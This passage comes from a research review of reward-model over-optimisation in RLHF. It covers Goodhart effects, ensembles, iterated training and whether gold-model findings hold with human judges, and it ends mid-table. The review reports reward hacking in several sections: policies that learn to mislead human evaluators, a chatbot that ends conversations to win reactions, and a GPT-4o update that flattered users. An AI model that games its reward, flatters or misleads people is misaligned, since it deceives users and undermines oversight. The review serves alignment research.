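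For best-of-n sampling, the KL values come from the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n rather than from measurement. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound. The true value can be much lower when a model often gives the same answer to a prompt. For example, if a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, the KL divergence cannot exceed 0.69, but the formula gives 10 for 60,000 samples.

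### What moves the peak

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With 90,000 training comparisons and the policy size held constant, α and β for best-of-n sampling changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy, and only β fell as the proxies grew. From these trends, the researchers could predict the peak gold score for different proxy sizes.

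A small change in β can move the reinforcement learning peak substantially. In the example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 raises the peak score from 0.90 to 1.55 and the KL divergence at the peak from 20 to 106.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training for four passes over the same data instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The threshold probably depends on the set-up, because later experiments trained useful proxies on 1,000 comparisons.

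Policy size had less effect than the researchers expected when they compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, so the larger policy did not appear to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much larger policies.

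Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Training settled at a lower KL divergence, but the policy's gold score at a given divergence was no higher. Its proxy score at a given divergence was higher, so the proxy overstated the policy's quality by more. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, but they suspect that the penalty's effect is sensitive to training settings.

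### Why the gold score falls

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that distinguishes several ways this can happen, two of which matter most here.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise. The responses with the highest proxy scores tend to be good, but they also tend to be lucky. If both parts follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, the expected gold score is

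proxy score × variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

With variances of 1 and 0.25, a response with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold score of 2.4, and one with a proxy score of 5 has an expected gold score of 4. The proxy overstates quality more at higher scores, but a higher proxy score still means a better response on average. This kind of error can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why the gold score falls.

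Extremal Goodhart can explain why proxy and gold scores diverge. It occurs when optimisation pushes the policy towards responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the relationship between the two scores no longer holds. For example, a policy optimised against a proxy that rewards length may write answers far longer than any in the data, well after extra length has stopped helping. Dai and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy on unsupported responses, as this explanation predicts.

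The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, so Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart. They attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart. On this interpretation, β falls for larger proxies because they score unfamiliar responses more accurately. This fits the curves, but the researchers did not test it by varying the two kinds of error separately.

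They also discussed adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy manipulates the proxy. They considered their 2022 models too weak for this and warned that the formulas might fail for models capable of it.

The explanation of regressional Goodhart assumes that the noise is normally distributed or bounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, where a few outputs receive scores that are far too high. Suppose the initial policy writes a certain worthless response once in a million attempts, and the proxy gives it a score of 10,000. A policy that writes it once in a thousand attempts raises its average proxy score by about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.006. A KL penalty barely discourages this, and the other 999 responses are no better than before. Whether training finds such a policy depends on how it is done. Limiting the range of the reward prevents the problem.

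### Ensembles and noisy labels

A gold model also lets researchers test remedies for over-optimisation cheaply. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single proxy with five. All five were trained on the same comparisons, but each had a different random starting point for its output layer and received the data in a different order. The researchers expected the five models to give similar scores to familiar responses and different scores to unfamiliar ones.

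They combined the five scores in three ways. Mean optimisation uses the average. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, and a multiple of 0.5 worked best for best-of-n sampling. In this invented example, one proxy greatly overrates response B:

| Response | Scores from five proxies | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
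|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The average favours B because of a single faulty score, while both cautious methods favour A.

Coste and colleagues used open models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. They ran the experiments both with perfect labels and with 25% of the labels reversed to imitate human disagreement.

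The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring those 12.5 million responses took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and no team could pay people to judge so many. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles achieved final gold scores up to about 30% higher than the single-proxy average when the labels were perfect, and up to 70–75% higher when they were noisy. The two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, but averaging the proxies' scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy.

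In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to eliminate it. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, and at that weight its final gold score was considerably lower. Ensembles still helped when the proxies were almost as large as the policy and when the researchers changed the amount of training data.

Reversing labels at random is a crude imitation of human noise. People disagree mostly about pairs of responses that are close in quality, but Coste and colleagues were equally likely to reverse the label on any pair. Their noisy labels may therefore do more damage than the same amount of human disagreement, which would exaggerate the benefit of an ensemble.

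Like AI judges, proxies in an ensemble can share a mistake if they learned from the same data, and neither cautious method corrects it. This may be one reason ensembles did much worse in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In its summarisation test, uncertainty-weighted ensembles of three reward models led to a win rate of about 6%, compared with 60% for the paper's own method, which suppresses policy updates where the reward model is unreliable. Using larger reward models in the ensemble made no difference. The ensembles were smaller than Coste and colleagues', and they may have been poorly tuned, since they were run as a baseline for a competing method. Whatever the cause, the 2023 results do not carry over to every set-up.

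### Later tests of the formulas

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy itself to make the chosen response in each comparison more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers trained policies of three sizes with three such methods and used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores.

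Quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The smallest policies, with 1 billion parameters, over-optimised almost immediately. Many of the policies that were allowed to move furthest from the initial policy reached their highest quality after only a quarter of the training data.

The logarithmic formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The rise and fall therefore seems common to all these methods, while the evidence for a separate logarithmic formula is weaker. The design differs from Gao and colleagues' because people labelled the training comparisons and GPT-4 only judged the results.

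Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, looked for a mathematical reason for the single peak. They compare over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Best-of-n sampling likewise tends to select responses that the proxy overrates, and more samples make this worse. Their theorem states that, as n grows, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If so, a developer who has true scores for some responses can find and use the best n, and they provide an algorithm for this.

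The theorem is too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose responses are good if their proxy scores fall between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 1%, and bad otherwise. A single sample is good 31% of the time. Picking the response with the highest proxy score gives a good one 42% of the time from 3 samples, 18% from 15, and 63% from 100, so quality rises, falls, and rises again as n grows. The conclusion does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, as it would if the proxy were reliable up to some score and increasingly misleading above it. A developer who finds one peak should therefore still test some much larger values of n.

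The effect of data was the least settled part of the original results, since Gao and colleagues found no clean pattern in how α and β changed with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold score with standard deviation σ. Two limits apply to the average gain:

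- A policy with a KL divergence of K from the initial one can gain at most σ√(2K).
- M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and nothing is known about any others. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The lower of the two limits applies, so the best possible gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of ln M, whichever is smaller. Optimising past the point where the limits meet brings no additional benefit. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, that point is a KL divergence of about 7.6. Doubling the comparisons to 200,000 moves it to 8.3 and raises the maximum gain by only about 4%.

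To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest gold score that each achieved with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself.

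These results strongly support slow, logarithmic growth, but not always the square root. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the root explained 99.0% and did slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The larger proxies supported the square root more clearly when the labels were noise-free. Aouad and colleagues generated noise with the Bradley–Terry formula, so labels were most likely to be reversed for close pairs. This changed 34% of labels, but the growth remained logarithmic.

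The experiment doesn't show whether a developer should collect more prompts or more comparisons per prompt. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. The gains may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The mathematical model assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas a real reward model learns features that apply to new responses.

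The older formulas from Gao and colleagues describe how the gold score rises and then falls for a given proxy. The new formula from Aouad and colleagues adds a description of how the height of the peak depends on the proxy's training data.

Researchers now use the same design for newer kinds of reward model. In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues experimented with generative judges trained on a gold model's labels and found that higher held-out accuracy often did not produce better policies.

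### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often repeat the whole cycle with comparisons from the improved policy. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but they used their reinforcement learning formula to predict its effect. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

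R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The gain over a single round is βd ln k. In the earlier example, with α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and a distance of 4.48, one round gives a score of 0.90, two give 1.52 and four give 2.14. Going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. New reward models reduce the loss associated with β but not the random error reflected in α.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up to the total distance. It must fail for large k, because it implies that a developer could raise the score without limit by dividing the same total distance into ever smaller rounds.

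In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and most of the proxies had 70 million. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new proxy on the labels and optimised a policy against it. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

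In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. In the main comparisons of how to reuse data, it stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues compared several ways to carry information from one round to the next:

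- Data. Training each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Using only the newest 1,000, or a mixed sample of the same size, was less effective but still much better than a single round.
- Reward models. Averaging the scores or the parameters of successive proxies was no better overall than using the newest one. Combining their scores worked better with larger proxies of 160 million parameters.
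- Policies. Restarting from the initial policy in every round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation.

Training on only the newest 1,000 comparisons kept the amount of data the same between rounds, so the improvement must have come from using responses closer to those of the current policy. Training on all the data also has the benefit of a larger dataset.

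The shrinking gains resemble Gao and colleagues' prediction, but the experiment does not test their formula. The most successful version restarted from the initial policy each time, so the distances did not accumulate, and its growing dataset probably changed α and β.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the old comparisons instead of collecting new labels. They give more weight to comparisons that the current policy is more likely to produce than the initial one. If the current policy is twice as likely as the initial one to write the first response and three times as likely to write the second, the comparison gets a weight of 6. They argue that a reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere should at least be accurate on the responses that the policy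 now writes.

In one set of summarisation tests with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 63% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 74% of the time when the reward model was retrained twice.

However, the weights may not account for most of this gain. Raw weights vary so much that training becomes unstable, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns even a weight of a million into 1.014. In each new stage, they also measured the KL penalty from the previous stage's policy rather than the initial one. In a separate run with a single random seed, this change alone raised the win rate from 60% to 68%, and the full method reached 72%.

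## Do gold-reward findings hold for real preference data?

Findings from gold-reward experiments carry over to real preference data only if people would label the comparisons and rate the policies much as the gold model does. Few studies have checked this, because checking requires the human judgments that the gold model replaces.

### What a gold model leaves out

A trained policy can perform worse than its developer hoped because the reward model mispredicts the labels, or because the labels may not reflect what people want. Only the first problem can occur in a gold-reward experiment, because the gold score defines quality. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. A reward model could have predicted every label correctly in that case and still rewarded the wrong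 behaviour.

A gold model is also more consistent than people. Gao and colleagues tried drawing labels at random instead of always marking the higher-scoring response as the winner, but the results were noisier, so they kept the fixed labels. Dai and colleagues say this consistency is one way their synthetic experiments differ from real ones.

The proxy and gold models may also make the same mistakes. In Gao and colleagues' work, both were versions of GPT-3. If both overrate a confident tone, a policy optimised against the proxy will sound more and more confident, and both scores will rise whether or not readers find the responses better. Gao and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their results may not transfer.

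Gold models also don't match people closely enough to rule out systematic errors that a proxy would copy. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) agreed with 75.2% of held-out preference labels. Label noise probably explains much of the remaining disagreement, but we can't tell from this figure how much comes from systematic errors.

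Leaving out these problems probably makes gold-reward experiments understate over-optimisation. Using small proxies has the opposite effect, because smaller proxies over-optimise more. Many of Gao and colleagues' proxies were far smaller than the policy, whereas Stiennon and colleagues used a reward model the same size as the policy. The net error could therefore go in either direction.

### Over-optimisation judged by people

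Stiennon and colleagues observed over-optimisation with human judges two years before Gao and colleagues studied it with a gold model. Stiennon's team trained several policies against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty, so that some stayed close to the initial policy and others moved far away, one reaching a KL divergence of 250. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written reference summaries, and the researchers checked the results against the reward model's predictions.

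Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

People supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the rise and fall can't be a quirk of gold models. But the evidence comes from one task and one reward model, an earlier version of the one used for the paper's main results. The researchers also didn't fit a formula to their curve, so it confirms the general shape that Gao and colleagues found but not the coefficients.

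Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling with ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality as judged by labellers peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any learned reward model. This matches the gold-model finding that a better proxy allows more useful optimisation. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from models that had only imitated human summaries, and on about 50% of pairs from the policy trained with reinforcement learning, no better than guessing.

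### Human, noisy and consistent labels

*AlpacaFarm*, the simulator with 13 artificial annotators, allows a closer comparison because Dubois and colleagues ran the same training methods with real annotators as well:

1. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open language model, on 10,000 demonstrations. This starting policy then wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions.
2. They collected labels from crowd workers, from the 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of the labels flipped, and from a single GPT-4 prompt.
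3. They trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimised against it in three ways. One was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The others were best-of-n sampling and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on best-of-n winners.
4. Judges compared the results with the responses of Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on 805 instructions. In each case, the judges were of the same kind as the labellers.

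The 16 crowd workers were chosen from an initial 34 because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of a set of test questions. Their training labels cost $3,000, and each evaluation of a finished policy cost $242.

With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as the methods pushed the reward model's score higher. The noisy simulated labels produced the same pattern, but with the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not fall. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that optimisation could safely continue for much longer and that choosing the best of 1,024 responses works much better than PPO, even though people preferred the PPO policy.

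Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels cause much of the over-optimisation, because they make the reward model worse. To measure inconsistency, they compared single annotations with the majority vote of three others. The average error was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy simulated annotators, 0.26 for the 13 simulated annotators without flipped labels and 0.10 for GPT-4. Flipping labels seemed to be enough to produce over-optimisation, and the effect was strongest when they combined this with the varied pool of annotators.

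Noise can't be the whole explanation, since Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation with perfectly consistent labels. They used smaller proxies than the 7-billion-parameter ones in *AlpacaFarm* and sampled up to 60,000 responses instead of 1,024. GPT-4's labels might also have led to over-optimisation with a weaker reward model or more optimisation. Because GPT-4 judged the policies trained on its own labels, its curve can't show whether people would have seen a decline.

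Dubois and colleagues did ask people to judge one policy trained on each kind of simulated label:

| Policy | Source of training labels | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | People | 55% |
| Best of 16 | People | 51% |
| PPO | Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting policy | None | 44% |
| PPO | Noisy simulated annotators | 43% |

Most win rates in the study have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The policy trained on noisy simulated labels scored 1 point below the starting policy, which could be chance. The 5-point advantage of human labels over GPT-4 labels is about two standard errors.

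Dubois and colleagues describe a trade-off between a simulator that reproduces human noise, which is good for studying training methods, and a single consistent judge, which produces a better policy. Yet the human labels were nearly as noisy as the simulated ones and produced the best policy. One likely reason is that the crowd workers' errors were scattered around preferences that the human evaluators shared, while the simulated labels combined noise with somewhat different preferences.

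### Do the same methods win?

A researcher who uses a simulator mainly wants to know which method to choose. Dubois and colleagues therefore compared win rates from a fully simulated process with those from a fully human one:

| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
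| Fine-tuning on 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting policy (10,000 demonstrations) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.94 for the systems trained in the study. It was 0.98 when systems not trained in the study, such as ChatGPT, were included. Those additional systems provide no evidence about training, because their two win rates differ only in who judged.

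The six methods in the table give exactly that figure, because one neighbouring pair swaps places. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders would agree as well or better, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. However, some of the methods are weak and easy to place, so the result is little evidence of whether a simulator could separate two good methods with similar results.

The simulated and human results match less closely on the size of each method's gain than on the methods' ranking. PPO improved on the starting policy by about 10 points in simulation and 11 with people. Expert iteration improved on it by 5 points in simulation and 1 with people. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses made no difference in simulation but lowered performance by 6 points with people. Each gain has an error of about 2.4 points, so these mismatches might be due to chance.

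Some of the agreement in rankings may come from a bias that people and AI judges share. Both the crowd workers and the simulated annotators preferred longer responses, and choosing the best of 16 raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. In the crowd workers' comparisons with Davinci003, the PPO policy won 55% of the time and ChatGPT won 53%. Dubois and colleagues attribute this surprising result to having asked ChatGPT for short answers. A method that is good at making responses longer would do well with both groups of annotators, but not necessarily with users who value brevity.

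The test also used only simple, single-turn instructions and policies based on one 7-billion-parameter model. Its results support using a simulator to shortlist methods, provided that people then compare the shortlisted methods.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Coste and colleagues' 2023 experiments with a gold model suggested that cautious ensembles could eliminate over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles on human comparisons and were less hopeful.

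The researchers trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then turned each model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. Two of the three tasks used human preferences, for Reddit summaries and for helpful dialogue. The third used labels for whether a summary is faithful to its source.

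The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models came from different pretraining runs, they ranked different responses first out of 16 more than half the time. The responses that each reward model scored highest also received lower scores from the others, and the drop was much larger when the pretraining differed. Disagreement grew as reinforcement learning changed the policy's responses.

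These results support Gao and colleagues' worry about correlated models. A judge that shares its pretraining with the proxy overrates the same responses, so it hides part of the over-optimisation. Shared preference data has a similar effect. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, and again with PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on them. The PaLM 2 evaluations showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made responses worse.

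The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the zero point of a reward model's scores, so taking the lowest or median score from several models would be meaningless without an adjustment. Eisenstein and colleagues adjusted for this by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

Ensembles of five reward models helped. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, the larger reward model scored summaries selected by a single reward model higher than those from the initial policy 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, the separately pretrained ensembles led to the least over-optimisation, but it still occurred in some runs with the smallest reward models.

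The remaining failures came from features that every member of an ensemble rewarded. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about 50% of the model's responses were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. Training for faithfulness to the source made summaries shorter and more likely to leave out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors.

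Averaging more reward models doesn't remove the error they share. Suppose the error in each score has a shared part with a variance of 0.25 and an independent part with a variance of 1. Averaging five scores reduces the total variance from 1.25 to 0.45, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.26, but it can never fall below 0.25. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for policies. As an ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is best according to the average reward, including any bias in that average.

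Human data may produce more shared errors than a gold model does because the two experiments define errors differently. If the gold model overrates lists, a proxy that learns to reward lists is correct by definition. If people supply the labels and a separate judge evaluates the policy, the same habit can count as an error. The studies also differ in how they trained policies. Coste and colleagues followed single runs, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy almost to convergence for each KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the policies, so their study shows a large growth in lists that the preference data doesn't support, but it doesn't show that quality fell.

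### A remedy tested without a gold model

Dai and colleagues are among the few who tested the same remedy both with and without a gold model. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), tries to keep the policy to responses that the reward model can score reliably. The reward model also learns to predict each next token in its training text. If the policy chooses a token with a predicted probability below 1 in 10,000, BSPO assigns it a value below the reward model's normal range. Other tokens keep their ordinary value, so the policy can move far from its starting point as long as it avoids these improbable tokens.

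BSPO's score from the gold model kept rising for all three proxy sizes, while most competing methods over-optimised. BSPO also outperformed them when the researchers corrupted 15% of the proxy's training labels, although every method's gold score was lower.

For the test without a gold model, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback's AI-labelled comparisons. It reached 83% accuracy on held-out pairs. They optimised policies against it and saved each one at steps 79 and 158. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than the one that labelled UltraFeedback, compared the policies' responses, and the researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time. The initial policy was rated 1178.

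| Method | Elo at step 79 | Elo at step 158 | Final win rate against the initial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1182 | 1164 | 47% |
| Ensemble using the lowest score | 1202 | 1195 | 52% |
| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 | 62% |

The proxy score rose throughout for all three methods. PPO's rating rose slightly and then fell, as expected under over-optimisation, but the evidence for this pattern is weak. Most of the reported win rates are consistent with a test set of 252 prompts, which implies a standard error of about 3 percentage points. PPO's final policy won 47% of comparisons with its own earlier version, less than one standard error below an even split. Two checkpoints are also too few to show where the rating peaked.

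The evidence that BSPO works better than PPO is stronger. Its final policy beat PPO's 63% of the time, about four standard errors above 50%, so the advantage that Dai and colleagues found with a gold model also held with GPT-4o as the judge. But GPT-4o comes from the same developer as the model that supplied the training labels, and the two probably share some preferences. The researchers describe GPT-4o as a stand-in for human evaluators. No people took part, so the result still needs to be tested with human judges.

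### When people reward the wrong thing

Even when people replace the gold model, the evaluation may not measure what the developer wants. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on question answering and programming, where the researchers could check whether an output was correct. RLHF raised human approval by 6.0% or 9.4% on question answering, depending on the training reward, and by 14.3% on programming, but correctness barely improved. After RLHF, people were more likely to accept wrong outputs, often with confidence.

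A gold model that imitated these evaluators would have rated the result a success. The paper also reports that policies trained on the true reward, when wrong, misled people far less often. This suggests that the other policies became misleading because their training reward was flawed, not because they were trained with reinforcement learning.

Users can also reward a fault in a live product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict when chatbot users would leave a "Love" reaction. In a test that randomly assigned users to different versions of the chatbot, a version that gave this reward model moderate weight received 9.7% more Love reactions than the baseline, and a version that gave it more weight received 28% more. The version with the most Love reactions had also begun to end conversations unnecessarily.

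A larger case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. A shorter statement from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

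The usual checks failed to stop the release. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

The user trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem. More of these ratings would have measured users' immediate reactions more precisely without showing whether the advice was good for them. The same difficulty arises in a gold-reward experiment when the proxy and gold models share a bias.

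The case is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its account an early assessment. It released several changes together and did not report a version that differed only in the feedback reward. It published no measurements from different stages of training, so we can't tell from the incident whether the updated model had passed a peak or had been learning the wrong target from the start.

A programmed reward that checks only final answers can score a lucky guess as highly as sound reasoning, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

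### Which findings carry over

The best-supported finding is that quality rises and then falls as optimisation continues. Stiennon et al. and Dubois et al. both saw this with human labels and human judges, on different tasks. Not every training run will necessarily reach the decline, since a strong reward model or an early stop may prevent it.

The ranking of methods also seems to carry over, at least when the differences are large. *AlpacaFarm* is the main evidence for this, and Dai and colleagues' test also supports it. The size of a method's benefit is less certain to carry over. For example, ensembles reduced over-optimisation with both gold and human labels, but only some of the gold-model results suggested that they could eliminate it.

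No comparable evidence exists for α and β, the coefficients in Gao and colleagues' formulas. None of the human studies described here estimated them, and doing so would require many judgments at many levels of optimisation. Gao and colleagues mention similar-looking curves on WebGPT, a second task, but only in a footnote.

The safe stopping point is even harder to transfer, because a small change in β can move it a long way. A gold model that resembles people fairly well could therefore still be a very misleading guide to when to stop. In *AlpacaFarm*, for example, GPT-4's judgments showed no decline in a set-up where human labels and judges had revealed one.

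A developer can instead look for the peak directly by having people judge checkpoints. At *AlpacaFarm*'s price of $242 per evaluation, judging 20 checkpoints would cost about $4,800. Each win rate would have an error of about 1.7 points, so the developer could detect a fall of 5 points or more but could not find the exact peak. The evaluators would also need to look for faults such as flattery and false claims, because a policy can develop these while its win rate is still rising.

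## Does held-out accuracy predict how good the trained policy will be?

Judging trained policies takes a lot of resources, so developers usually choose a reward model by its held-out accuracy before they train anything against it. Held-out accuracy works for rejecting bad reward models, but it is a much weaker guide for choosing among reasonably good ones. Sometimes the more accurate of two reward models produces the worse policy.

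### Why accuracy can mislead

A test set stays the same while training changes the policy, so a reward model's test score describes its accuracy at the start of training. Dai and colleagues found that their proxy reward model's accuracy was 58% on responses containing tokens that its training data did not support, compared with 76% otherwise. With the usual training methods, the number of these tokens per response rose sharply when over-optimisation set in, whereas their own method kept it low throughout. Test scores would still rank reward models correctly later in training if the models all lost the same amount of accuracy, but there is no reason to expect that.

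Held-out accuracy is also an average, so it doesn't show which mistakes the policy can exploit. Suppose one response in 100 ends with a phrase that the reward model scores above everything else, and that these responses are always bad. A random pair contains exactly one of them about 2% of the time, so the flaw lowers accuracy by only 2 points. But best-of-100 sampling will select a response with the phrase on 63% of prompts, and reinforcement learning can train the policy to end every response with it. A second reward model might lose 10 points through scattered mistakes on close pairs and do far less harm, because the two responses in a close pair are about equally good.

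Raychev and colleagues show how this works in DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons. Let Δ measure how much the policy's preference for the better response over the worse one has grown since the start of training. The loss is −ln σ(bΔ) if the label is right and −ln σ(−bΔ) if it is wrong, where b is a fixed setting and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula. The gradients of these two losses always differ by b times the gradient of Δ, so the damage from a wrong label depends on how the two responses in that pair differ.

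Two judges that each get 200 of 1,000 pairs wrong both have an accuracy of 80%, but they can affect the policy differently. If the first judge's mistakes favour the longer response 100 times and the shorter one 100 times, their effects on length roughly cancel. If the second judge's mistakes all favour the longer response, the policy learns to write longer responses. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for their results, but they did not test it by measuring the gradients.

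### How two benchmarks are built

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The second contains 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following, whose answers a program can check. One of four language models answered each prompt 32 times. The researchers generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, since those are of little use for testing a reward model.

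Each prompt has 32 answers, so best-of-n sampling can be simulated for n from 1 to 32. The measure at each n is how often the answer the reward model scores highest is correct. On the programming questions, many reward models showed over-optimisation.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* to be harder than the original RewardBench and to avoid prompts from the tests developers later use on their policies. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots.

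| Part | Prompts | What the right response does | How the researchers identified it |
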